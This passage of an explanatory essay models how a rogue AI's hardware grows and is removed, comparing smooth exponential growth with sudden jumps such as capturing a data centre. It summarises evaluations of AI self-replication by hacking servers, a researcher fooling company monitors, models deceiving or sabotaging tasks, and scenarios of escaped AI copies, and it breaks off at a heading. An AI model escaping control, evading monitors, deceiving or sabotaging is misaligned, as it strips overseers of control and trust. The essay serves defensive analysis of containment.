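# Jump processes versus smooth exponential growth in models of rogue AI containment

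## What rogue AI containment means and why sudden gains matter

Rogue AI containment is the effort to keep an AI system that has escaped human control from gathering enough computing power to become very hard to stop. People who model the problem often compare how fast the system gains resources with how fast defenders take them away. If the defenders are faster, the system shrinks. This approach works when resources arrive in small, steady amounts, but it does not account for a single large theft. The right defence depends a good deal on how often such thefts happen and how big they are.

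A rogue AI is an AI system running outside the control of its developer and its operator. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses a narrower definition, following the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which the AI has escaped human control and is also pursuing its own goals. Those goals matter little for a model of growth, because a program that spreads on someone's past instructions, and that nobody can now call back, occupies chips just as a program with its own goals does. A stolen model that still obeys the thieves is a different case, since it has an operator and the police can pursue the thieves.

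Copies of an AI model are cheap to store but expensive to run, so the hardware a rogue AI holds is a useful measure of its size. The unit here is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The foothold is the hardware the rogue AI holds when the containment model starts, such as a few rented servers or part of a company's own cluster. Removal is anything that takes hardware back from the AI, such as a cloud provider closing an account or the owner of a hacked server wiping it. The removal rate is the fraction of the rogue AI's hardware that defenders shut down or reclaim per month.

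Gruetzemacher (2026) presents a framework for incidents in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. It divides the response into containment and threat neutralization, and adds resilience, meaning infrastructure and institutions prepared to limit the damage. In terms of growth, containment keeps the rogue AI's holdings below the danger threshold, the level at which removal stops working well, while neutralization reduces them to zero.

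### From escape to evasion

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the rogue replication threat model in 2024. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) credit this threat model with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR already had a related concept, "autonomous replication and adaptation", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had threat models centered on self-replication, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). This literature describes much the same chain of events throughout.

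First, the system gets loose. It might copy its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, to a machine its developer does not control, or someone might steal or leak them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which set out the older METR idea, deliberately left escape out of the list of required abilities so that the test would still bound the risk after a leak or theft. Open-weight models do not need to escape, because their developers publish the weights.

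Then it needs money, which could come from freelance work or cybercrime, according to the 2023 paper. It can use the money to buy computing power and run another copy, which can earn money too. This loop makes the growth exponential because the gain in each period is proportional to what the system already holds. A population that doubles in two months therefore doubles again in the next two. The system also has to avoid shutdown throughout, and having more copies helps. Air and colleagues point out that defenders must disable every copy to contain a spreading agent.

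A rogue AI that breaks into machines instead of renting them doesn't have to save up money first. Most of the problems with smooth growth models come from this difference.

The 2023 paper argues that risk becomes much harder to bound once a system can run for years in thousands or millions of copies outside human control. On that view, 10,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable illustrative threshold for how much hardware is dangerous. Air and colleagues ran one capable open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on two H100s. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would hold 5,000 copies, each able to handle several tasks at once. The threshold is a convention, because no experiment shows that removing a rogue AI starts to fail at exactly that amount of hardware. A leaner model would reach thousands of copies on less hardware, and a frontier model would need more.

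*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication combined with adaptation creates evolutionary pressure, in which copies that hide better, earn more or resist interference would crowd out the rest. If so, the compounding rate would gradually rise. But this requires copies that differ from one another, and copying a weights file produces identical ones. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can replicate and evolve under selection, but also that selection lowers their mutation rates, and that a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero. Hintze judges it technically and economically infeasible for now for large models to reproduce by teaching their offspring. Copying is therefore the realistic route for large models, which makes a constant compounding rate a fair first assumption, although copies with identical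 weights can still run with different instructions and tools.

### What tests have found since 2024

When METR published its model, there was little evidence about the separate steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 86 tasks in 20 families, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, deploying copies on new machines, and persisting there without coming back under human control. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of them on the hardest variants. Models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated bank identity check and struggled to set up lasting deployments.

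From these results, the institute claimed only that a model probably cannot replicate on its own if it cannot do the component tasks. Even a model that can do all of them might fail to replicate, because it would have to do them in sequence and undetected.

Scores then rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The institute still thought success in real-world conditions was unlikely, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The pattern of failures is more useful for a containment model than the average score. Models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them, so they looked able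 to grow but poor at resisting removal.

Air and colleagues tested the copying step end to end in 2026. They instructed agents to break into a server, install a working copy of an AI model there and start it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, managed this in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed it in 81%. These Claude agents tried to install the open Qwen weights because they have no access to their own. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, a single prompt on one machine. It copied itself through three more machines, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

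That is under an hour per copy, but the rate is mostly not alarming, because each target had a single easy vulnerability, no layers of defence, and a suitable AI chip available. The internet has a limited number of such machines, so a shortage of hardware would constrain a real outbreak long before copying speed did. The experiments also measured whether agents can replicate when told to, not whether they would try without being told. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that is closer to a contest with defenders, in which the agent faces persistent threats of termination.

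Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

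METR's own view has also shifted. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR repeated its earlier judgment that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose a risk of rogue replication. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is less reassuring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor them. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

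METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents could not hide a large-scale rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, at least when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an adversary. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to get through hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power.

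In a containment model, this means a plausible foothold and a high removal rate, but the removal rate depends on someone looking. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR therefore thinks that doing the same would be very hard for current models, which do their difficult reasoning in readable text.

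The finding is tentative, partly because companies could leave the exercise silently before approving any disclosure, as METR acknowledges. The assessment also covers only the four weeks to March 16, 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months. The OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident happened after that period, and METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation of it dated August 26.

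### Ten chips a week, or a cluster overnight

Suppose a rogue AI starts with 100 H100-equivalents and buys ten more each week. At that fixed rate, it would need about 19 years to reach 10,000 and would pose little threat in the meantime. But it pays for the chips from its earnings, which grow with the number of copies at work. Buying 40 chips in the first month is 40% growth, and at a steady 40% a month the AI would pass 10,000 during the fourteenth month, which is why defenders want to act early.

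If defenders remove half of the holdings each month, the rogue AI gains 40 chips and loses 50 in the first month, which leaves 90. In the second month it gains 36 and loses 45, which leaves 81. The net growth rate (the compounding rate minus the removal rate) is minus 10% a month, so the population shrinks towards zero. Published growth models, including EleutherAI's 2026 model of uncooperative AI labour, include more factors, but the basic result, growth or decline, depends on the sign of the net growth rate.

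A second rogue AI starts with the same 100 chips and faces the same defenders. One night it obtains a data centre's administrator credentials and takes over 12,000 chips. This jump could not be foreseen from the monthly figures, and the net growth rate was negative throughout. If defenders could keep removing half of its chips each month, its holdings would fall back below 10,000 within two months. The danger threshold reflects the assumption that they can't, because a system that large can spread itself thinly or fight back.

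That assumption is questionable. The owner of a captured cluster notices the missing chips and can shut them down, and METR's finding on high-priority shutdown efforts suggests that in early 2026 the owner would have succeeded. A large gain that disappears after six hours may do little lasting harm. So a model with sudden gains has to account for how long the rogue AI keeps what it takes, as well as how much it takes.

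A resource jump is a gain of this kind, large relative to current holdings and arriving in one event. The arrival rate is the expected number of jumps per month. At an arrival rate of 0.02, a jump comes once in fifty months on average, but if jumps occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within a year is about one in five. Removal still helps, because the faster a foothold shrinks, the less time it has to gain from a jump. A foothold that shrinks by 10% a month takes more than three years to fall below a single chip, and a jump could come at any point in that time.

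Most jumps would be small, such as the capture of a poorly guarded server or two, so the danger depends largely on how likely the rare large ones are. If jump sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, very large jumps are far more likely than under an exponential distribution. For example, if jumps average 100 chips and their sizes follow an exponential distribution, a jump of more than 10,000 chips will in practice never happen. Under a Pareto distribution with the same average and an exponent of 1.5, a common heavy-tailed alternative, about one jump in 5,000 is that large. Someone who had watched a few dozen small jumps could easily fail to tell the two distributions apart, and so not know whether the data-centre capture is practically impossible or merely rare.

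Jumps may change both whether a rogue AI counts as contained and how defenders should try to contain it. In the smooth model, a rogue AI with a negative net growth rate is contained, because it can never reach the danger threshold from below. With jumps, there is only a crossing probability, the chance that rogue resources reach that threshold within a stated period, which may be negligible or may be most of the risk. Defenders with a fixed budget can spend it on slowing the weekly purchases, through identity checks and closed accounts, or on guarding the few places where a rogue AI could gain thousands of chips at once. Guarding looks attractive if those places really are few, but much less so if a blocked rogue AI would try another cluster.

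## Build the smooth-growth model first

The simplest containment model follows one quantity and uses two rates. Let R be the rogue AI's hardware in H100-equivalents, g the monthly rate at which it compounds when nobody interferes, and c the removal rate. In a short interval dt the AI gains gR dt and loses cR dt, so its holdings change at the rate

dR/dt = (g − c)R.

Dividing by R and integrating from the start, when the AI holds its foothold R0, gives

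R(t) = R0 exp((g − c)t).

This is standard population dynamics applied to chips. Both rates are continuous, so they differ slightly from monthly percentages. At c = 0.25, defenders would clear about 22% of a fixed stock in a month, and a chip would stay in rogue hands for four months on average. In practice, c can be estimated from how long rogue accounts survive. If cloud providers typically take four months to close them, c is about 0.25.

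### A foothold of 100 chips

The foothold is still 100 H100-equivalents and the danger threshold is still 10,000. With an illustrative g of 0.15 a month, the AI doubles its hardware every 4.6 months if defenders do nothing. If defenders achieve c = 0.25, the net growth rate is −0.10 and the AI's holdings halve about every 7 months, leaving roughly nine H100-equivalents after two years. If they achieve only c = 0.05, the net growth rate is +0.10 and the AI reaches the threshold in 46 months.

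The waiting time is the natural logarithm of the ratio of threshold to foothold, divided by the net growth rate: ln(10,000/100)/0.10 = 46 months. Because of the logarithm, even large changes in the foothold or threshold have a modest effect. Doubling the foothold shortens the wait by only 7 months, and a threshold ten times higher lengthens it by 23. An error of a factor of two or three in the threshold therefore has little effect on the waiting time in this model.

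An error in the rates has a far larger effect. Raising the removal rate c from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the wait to 92 months, and raising it to 0.14 extends the wait to 38 years. At 0.15, removal matches growth and the AI stays at 100 chips. Extra removal is therefore most valuable just below this break-even point. Above it, extra removal still shortens the time in which a shrinking rogue AI can do damage. At c = 0.25, the AI uses 1,000 chip-months of computing (100 divided by 0.10) before it disappears.

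A constant c is a generous assumption about defenders, because it means they reclaim 25 chips a month from an AI with 100 chips and 2,500 a month from one with 10,000. Suppose instead that investigators can close only 25 chips' worth of accounts a month, however many chips the AI has. Then dR/dt = 0.15R − 25, and the outcome depends on the AI's initial size. An AI that starts with 100 chips gains 15 a month and loses 25, so it shrinks until it dies out, while one that starts with 200 gains 30 and loses 25, so it keeps growing. The tipping point is about 167 chips. Real defenders probably fall somewhere between these cases, since a large outbreak attracts more investigators but also takes longer to trace.

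New footholds can also keep appearing, through leaks or people who release agents on purpose. If they add s chips a month, the equation becomes dR/dt = s + (g − c)R, and when net growth is negative, the holdings settle at s/(c − g) instead of falling to zero. In the running example, 10 new chips a month would sustain a rogue population of 100 chips indefinitely, and sustaining 10,000 would take 1,000 a month. So a rogue population can persist for years without posing much threat, and its persistence alone isn't a sign that containment is failing.

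### The rogue share of all AI resources

Counting chips leaves out everyone else's growth. A rogue AI with 10,000 H100-equivalents would face much stronger opposition in a world where defenders run AI on millions of chips than in one where they run it on thousands. Let A be the AI resources that remain under human control, which the model treats as aligned, and let them grow at the rate a. The rogue share of all AI resources is x = R/(R + A), and the quotient rule gives

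x' = (R'A − RA')/(R + A)².

Putting in R' = (g − c)R and A' = aA turns this into

x' = (g − a − c)x(1 − x).

This is the logistic equation. The factor x(1 − x) makes the share change slowly near 0 and 1 and fastest at one half, producing an S-shaped curve. The odds x/(1 − x) are easier to work with because they grow or shrink exponentially at the rate g − a − c.

Suppose rogue resources outgrow aligned ones by 0.05 a month and nobody removes any. A 1% share corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% share to even odds, so the AI needs ln(99)/0.05, about 92 months, to get from one to the other. It spends the first 48 of those months getting from 1% to 10%. Any removal rate above 0.05 reverses the trend. (A 1% share would be an enormous rogue AI by the standard of the 100-chip foothold, which holds a minute fraction of the world's AI hardware.)

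The rogue AI's chip count can rise while its share of resources stays flat or falls. If g = 0.15, a = 0.10 and c = 0.05, its holdings grow at a rate of 0.10 a month and pass 10,000 after 46 months, as before, but aligned resources grow just as fast, so the rogue share stays constant. With c = 0.10, the share falls while the AI's holdings still grow towards the threshold. The better measure depends on the harm. A few thousand copies working on a pathogen are dangerous however many chips everyone else has, so the count matters more there. In a long contest with defenders who use AI themselves, the share is the better guide.

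This derivation assumes that removal switches hardware off. Often the owner would get the machine back instead, which adds cR to the aligned side and changes the equation to x' = (g − a)x(1 − x) − cx. Epidemiologists use the same form for diseases that people can catch again after recovering. The condition for a small share to shrink is unchanged, but if removal is too weak to meet it, the rogue share now levels off instead of approaching 100%. With g − a = 0.05 and c = 0.02, it levels off at 60%.

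### Can the aligned majority keep pace?

The only quantity in the share equation that defenders don't control directly is g − a, the rogue AI's growth advantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives a reason to think this advantage could be close to zero. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence, in a flexible form that lets them decide later how to use it.

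Christiano builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of humans each control another 1%. If every group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and humans keep 99%. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategy, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some strategies depend on having many allies with the same values.

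In the share equation, successful copying means g = a. The rogue share then stays at 1% without removal, and any removal makes it shrink. So an aligned majority doesn't have to outgrow a rogue AI to contain it. Christiano points out that a large coalition can also stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying it, an option the symmetry argument leaves out. In a containment model, c measures this intervention.

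Christiano calls the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is alignment, because if people can build capable AI but not aligned AI, the aligned side has nothing comparable to grow with. Several of the others apply directly to rogue AI. An agent willing to get resources in ways other people object to could pull ahead unless the majority agrees to crush it. A rogue AI that breaks into servers has this advantage, because a law-abiding defender won't steal chips in return. A small group might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets a larger share, and people who want to survive in that world can't copy the threat.

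Another failure occurs when the AI saves more than humans do. If the AI puts all its resources into future influence while humans put in a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the underlying dynamics. The AI's odds improve roughly tenfold and then stay there. At a growth advantage of 0.05 a month, the same improvement would take about four years.

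In the comments on the post, Wei Dai argued that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, which would give an advantage to an AI that can find such strategies. Another commenter accepted that humans who hold 99% of resources, have solved alignment and aren't fighting among themselves would probably keep their 99%, but wondered how the world would get there, since unaligned AI seems most likely in a world that has not solved alignment. This objection is weaker for a rogue AI that starts with 100 stolen chips, because the aligned side already holds most resources, unless most of that side consists of AI systems whose alignment nobody has verified.

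### EleutherAI's model of AI development

In 2026 EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, published a model that addresses that worry. It covers AI labour inside AI development, meaning the work that AI systems do to build the next generation of AI, but not escaped copies. The uncooperative labour in it runs on the developers' own chips, with no footholds or stolen servers. But it shows how a share model behaves once accidents, hiding and imperfect detection are included, and EleutherAI tried to calibrate it from published data.

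The model divides AI labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it and it tends to spread to successor systems. Labour is counted by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. A fixed amount of human labour works alongside both pools and matters less as AI labour grows.

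Uncooperative labour has two sources, leakage and self-propagation. Leakage is uncooperative labour that humans and cooperative AI produce by accident, for instance through a training process that rewards the wrong thing. It runs in only one direction, since mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative. Self-propagation is uncooperative labour producing more of itself, either because new training pipelines carry over the practices of old ones or because uncooperative systems deliberately shape their successors.

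A stock of monitoring, made up of audits, filters and corrected training data, counteracts these flows. Developers document a kind of misbehaviour before they fix it, and only the fixes reduce the flow. A competing stock of evasion grows because uncooperative AI works on avoiding detection, and because larger, more automated systems are harder to oversee even when nobody is hiding anything. The fraction of misbehaviour that developers observe is monitoring divided by the sum of monitoring and evasion.

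Write q for the uncooperative share, h for human labour relative to AI labour, L for leakage, k for the strength of self-propagation relative to cooperative labour, and f for the fraction of misbehaviour that fixes intercept. New uncooperative labour is then U = (1 − f)(L + kq), and the share follows

q' = γ(U/F − q),

where F is all new labour and γ = 1.75 sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. The share moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new production. F equals 1 − q + h + kq, minus the intercepted labour that gets destroyed. An output filter throws a flagged action away, whereas retraining turns a misbehaving model into a useful one. EleutherAI assumes that 70% of intercepted labour is lost. The reclaimed and switched-off chips in the rogue share equation differ in the same way.

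The prime in this equation denotes a derivative with respect to growth in AI labour rather than calendar time. Both pools' growth rates contain the same speed factor, which cancels when EleutherAI applies the quotient rule. A fast takeoff therefore follows the same path as a slow one, in less time. Similarly, adding the same amount to g and a in the simpler share equation changes nothing, because only their difference enters.

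### From 5% to a quarter

EleutherAI starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%. OpenAI's monitors had flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's production traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's, and Google DeepMind's Gram audits found Gemini models sabotaging about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. EleutherAI assumes that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true rate 5%. Neither source measures self-propagating misbehaviour, and EleutherAI acknowledges that most misbehaviour today doesn't propagate itself. It treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating because it expects more of it to become so.

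| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share at the start | 5% | 2.5% observed, divided by the observed fraction |
| Observed fraction of misbehaviour | 50% | Tests of AI monitors and detection rates in cybersecurity, with a range of 30–90% |
| Leakage per unit of cooperative or human labour | 0.062 | Solved backwards, assuming that today's share is in balance |
| Self-propagation, k | 1 | Parity with cooperative labour, for lack of data |
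| Fix rate per unit of growth | 1.27 | Five Anthropic model cards, in which scores for known misbehaviour halve in about four months |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Judgement that a hiding AI would try harder than its monitors |
| Human labour relative to AI labour at the start | 5 | Estimated 20% speed-up from AI assistance |

Much of the result depends on the value of k, which is the least well-supported input. EleutherAI cites the strategy-stealing assumption as one reason for parity. Under this assumption, if uncooperative AI finds a good way to spread its traits, cooperative AI may be able to copy it. EleutherAI acknowledges that this argument is weak support for a precise number.

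With these values in the published equations, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles near 25%. At the start, humans do most of the work, and leakage accounts for 88% of new uncooperative labour. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language companion to the model, also describes current uncooperative behaviour as almost all leakage. Fixes intercept 28% of new uncooperative labour, and the rest makes up about 5% of all new labour, so the share barely moves at first.

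As AI labour grows, humans do a smaller share of the work and self-propagation dominates. At the plateau, 25 of every 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative. Those 25 reproduce themselves, and leakage from the other 75 adds 4.65, for a total of 29.65. By this stage evasion has reduced the intercepted fraction to about 19%, so 24 units get through. Interception also destroys some labour, which leaves total new production at 96 units, so the uncooperative share stays at a quarter. The ability to hide accounts for a large part of this outcome, since the plateau would have been about 16% if the intercepted fraction had stayed at 28%.

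The uncooperative pool plateaus because leakage keeps adding to it, just as a steady supply of new footholds keeps a rogue population alive. Without leakage, the pool at k = 1 would lose slightly more to fixes than it gained each round and would die out. Leakage alone would hold the share near 5%, and self-propagation raises it to 25%.

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises slowly. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, and the uncooperative share crosses EleutherAI's high-risk line of 10% roughly 1.4 years later. It passes 20% more than five years after AI labour overtakes human labour. The calendar dates depend on the assumption that AI labour doubles every five months, and EleutherAI's range is three to seven months.

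Small changes in the inputs can change whether the share stays below 10%. Halving leakage, lowering k to less than 0.7 or tripling the monitoring effort would each keep it there. Faster fixes help less, because developers can fix only what they have found. The rate of fixes would have to rise about sixfold to keep the share below 10%, and even an extremely high rate leaves it at about 8%. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the share ends up around 1.5%. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of cases. EleutherAI considers its model reliable only while cooperative labour is a large majority, so the 25% figure is best read as a sign that the central path leaves the safe region.

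The initial uncooperative share hardly matters in the long run. EleutherAI found that a lower initial share leads to the same plateau, and under the same equations a share that began at 50% would drift slowly down towards 25%. A one-off increase would therefore mostly fade away, which makes the model awkward to use for studying sudden gains. But EleutherAI left out what would make such a gain last. It acknowledges that a large uncooperative pool might attack or capture cooperative labour, and that the cooperative side might run out of capacity to suppress it. Both could happen if an AI escaped and stole a cluster.

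The correspondence with containment is otherwise quite close. Leakage corresponds to new escapes, self-propagation to g, and the intercepted fraction to c. EleutherAI lists autonomous replication among the channels through which uncooperative behaviour could spread. Removal is the largest difference, because a developer who corrects a training pipeline improves every later system built with it, whereas a provider that closes one rogue account leaves the other copies running.

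### A scenario with a million rogue AIs

EleutherAI's percentages don't measure how many escaped copies to expect. The closest substitute is a scenario by Ånestrand (2025), *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, which branches off from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In Ånestrand's version, someone releases the weights of a capable model in mid-2026. People deploy copies carelessly or on purpose, often with some cryptocurrency to start with, and the population grows exponentially before governments can organise a response. It reaches about 100,000 instances in November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

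Seventy percent of the November population exists to earn money, partly because people give those AIs more to start with and partly because an AI devoted to earning can pay for more copies. Many still send income to whoever deployed them, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them anymore. At two H100s per copy, as in Air and colleagues' experiment, 100,000 instances would occupy 200,000 H100-equivalents, twenty times the danger threshold in the running example.

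If the count reaches a million in April 2027, the net growth rate since November is about 0.46 a month, or a doubling every six weeks. The rate would then fall to about 0.18 a month between April and July, when the count reaches 1.7 million. The slowdown reflects shutdown efforts, stricter identity checks at cloud providers, and what Ånestrand calls saturation, the point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult. A reply under the LessWrong copy of *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, apparently from Ånestrand, puts the limit at a few million instances because each instance runs such a large model.

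Saturation is easy to add to the equation for R. If the growth rate falls linearly as holdings approach a ceiling K, then dR/dt = (g(1 − R/K) − c)R, and holdings level off at K(1 − c/g). With g = 0.15 and c = 0.05, that is two thirds of K, so the AI in the running example would never reach 10,000 chips if fewer than 15,000 were available for it to rent or steal. A ceiling helps defenders, and measures such as identity checks may lower it as well as slow the AI's growth toward it.

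These counts are estimates made for a story and shouldn't be used as data. METR thought small deployments inside AI companies were plausible in early 2026, which is far from 100,000 surviving instances by November. The scenario is still useful because it gives a cause for its tenfold rise in early 2027. China steals a frontier model called Agent-2, both superpowers deploy it for cyberwarfare, and its weights leak. Within a month, anyone with the hardware can run the stronger model, and it soon replaces most of the existing rogue population. Someone who saw only the three totals would fit a smooth curve through them and miss the leak.

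### What constant rates recommend

Under these models, defenders should get the net growth rate below zero and keep it there, and it doesn't matter how they reduce it. In the running example, identity checks that lower g by 0.10 a month do as much as faster takedowns that raise c by 0.10, so defenders should buy whichever is cheaper. The cheapest reductions are usually in the busiest channels, such as rented accounts, payment services and common software vulnerabilities, because small improvements there affect a large flow every month.

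EleutherAI makes similar recommendations. Its central estimate is that safety needs roughly three times as much investment. It also warns against aiming to be in good shape at one decisive moment, because control in its model depends on processes that continue long afterwards. Faster aligned growth can also change the result of the share equation, but it is a weaker means of containment because it doesn't reduce the rogue AI's holdings and it creates more clusters for a rogue AI to steal.

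All of this assumes that the rates are constant or change gradually. EleutherAI lists constant leakage, self-propagation and fix rates among its model's limitations, and notes that a sudden jump in leakage would produce abrupt failure instead of a slow rise. To imitate *AI 2027*, in which a system called Agent-4 is suddenly far less cooperative than its predecessor, EleutherAI tried a jump in leakage to 0.9. The uncooperative share climbed from about 25% to nearly 100% by the time AI labour had grown another tenfold. Holding the share to just over 10% at that level of leakage would take about thirty times as much fixing and monitoring. In a separate test, rates that fluctuated over time also made the outcome worse.

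Those experiments change how fast the uncooperative pool grows. Capturing a data centre changes R directly, and R(t) = R0 exp((g − c)t) has no term for a sudden change in R.

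## Add jumps and choose their form

A model with jumps must specify when they arrive and how each one changes the rogue AI's holdings. Standard probability theory covers both. The numbers continue the illustrative running example, in which holdings decay at a net rate of 0.10 a month (g = 0.15, c = 0.25).

The usual starting point for arrivals is the Poisson process. Cut time into very short slices of length h. In each slice a jump arrives with probability λh, where λ is the arrival rate, and the outcome in one slice has no influence on any other. The chance of exactly n jumps in t months is then

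P(n) = e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!

At λ = 0.02, or one jump every 50 months on average, a given 50-month period has a 37% chance of containing no jumps, a 37% chance of containing one and a 26% chance of containing more. The waits between jumps follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so after four years without a jump, the chance of one in the fifth is still 21%, the same as in the first. A quiet spell therefore doesn't change the estimated chance of a jump unless it leads defenders to revise their estimate of λ.

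A Poisson process assumes that a jump could come on the first day, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a series of random jumps and notes that an event made up of several waiting stages generally doesn't have an exponential waiting time. Suppose capturing a data centre takes three steps in order, such as finding credentials, gaining administrator rights and installing copies, and each step takes 16.7 months on average. The total still averages 50 months, but the chance of finishing within a year is about 4%, compared with 21% for a single exponential wait with the same average. A Poisson process therefore overstates the early danger from a lone rogue AI that has to work through a long plan. It better describes opportunities that turn up by accident, such as a leaked password.

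### Merton's equation, term by term

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, combined Poisson arrivals with smooth growth. Merton was pricing stock options, and the standard theory assumed that a share price can move only a little in a short time. Real prices sometimes leap on important news. Merton's equation for a share price S, now known as a jump-diffusion, is

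dS/S = (α − λk)dt + σ dZ + dq.

The left side is the proportional change in price over an instant dt. On the right, α is the expected return from all causes, including jumps. The term σ dZ adds ordinary noise, where Z is a Brownian motion (a continuous random path whose change over t months is normally distributed with variance t) and σ sets the strength of the noise. The last term, dq, is zero except when a jump arrives. The jump multiplies the price by a random factor Y, and dq equals Y − 1. The average of Y − 1 is k, so jumps contribute λk to the expected return. Merton subtracts λk from the steady part because α already includes it.

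For a rogue AI it is easier to start from the growth between jumps, since this is what defenders see in most months. Replacing α − λk with g − c gives

dR/R = (g − c)dt + σ dZ + (Y − 1)dN,

where N counts the jumps so far. The solution is

R(t) = R0 exp((g − c − σ²/2)t + σZ(t)) × Y1 × Y2 × … × Yn,

with one factor for each of the n jumps up to time t. Without noise or jumps, this is the smooth formula again. The σ²/2 is there because proportional ups and downs don't cancel: a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original. In containment, the noise would be months in which earnings or account closures run somewhat above or below average. The running example sets σ to zero.

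A larger σ cannot replace the jumps, even if it produces the same variance. Suppose each jump is a tenfold gain and λ is 0.02 per month. A σ of about 0.33 gives the logarithm of holdings the same monthly variance. The chance of a tenfold gain on any given day is about 1 in 1,500 in the jump model, but in the noise model it is a 39-standard-deviation event, which in practice will never happen. Merton found the same problem for people who sell options and hedge them as if prices moved smoothly. They earn slightly more than they should in quiet periods and take a large loss when the price jumps, and no finite variance in the formula would have protected them.

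### Three kinds of jump

Jumps in Merton's model multiply the price, which is natural for shares but only sometimes right for chips. A rogue AI that captures a cluster gains whatever hardware is there, so its holdings make an additive jump from R to R + D, where D is the number of chips at the site. Capturing 1,000 chips multiplies the holdings of an AI with 100 chips by eleven, but increases those of an AI with 10,000 chips by only a tenth.

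A multiplicative jump takes holdings from R to YR. It suits events in which the gain is proportional to what the AI already has, such as a software flaw that lets every copy take over the machines next to it. Ten times as many copies take over ten times as many machines, at least until vulnerable machines run short.

A jump can also change the growth rate without immediately changing the AI's holdings. Suppose the AI finds a new way to spread that raises g from 0.15 to 0.35 while c stays at 0.25. The net growth rate rises from −0.10 to +0.10. If software vendors close the route after 11.5 months, the AI ends up with ten times as many chips as it would otherwise have had, because 0.20 × 11.5 is the natural logarithm of ten. A temporary change in the growth rate is therefore equivalent to a multiplicative jump spread over several months. A permanent change is more serious because it can turn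 a shrinking outbreak into a growing one, and this is hard to see in the chip count at first. The leak of Agent-2 in Ånestrand's scenario is an example of a jump in the growth rate.

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters even if the rate never changes. Suppose half of all outbreaks have a net growth rate of −0.30 and half have +0.10. The growing half will pass 10,000 chips within four years, even though the average rate is −0.10. EleutherAI likewise warns that variation in how well misbehaving AI propagates its traits can greatly increase the risk of takeover.

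### Tenfold gains and the average that misleads

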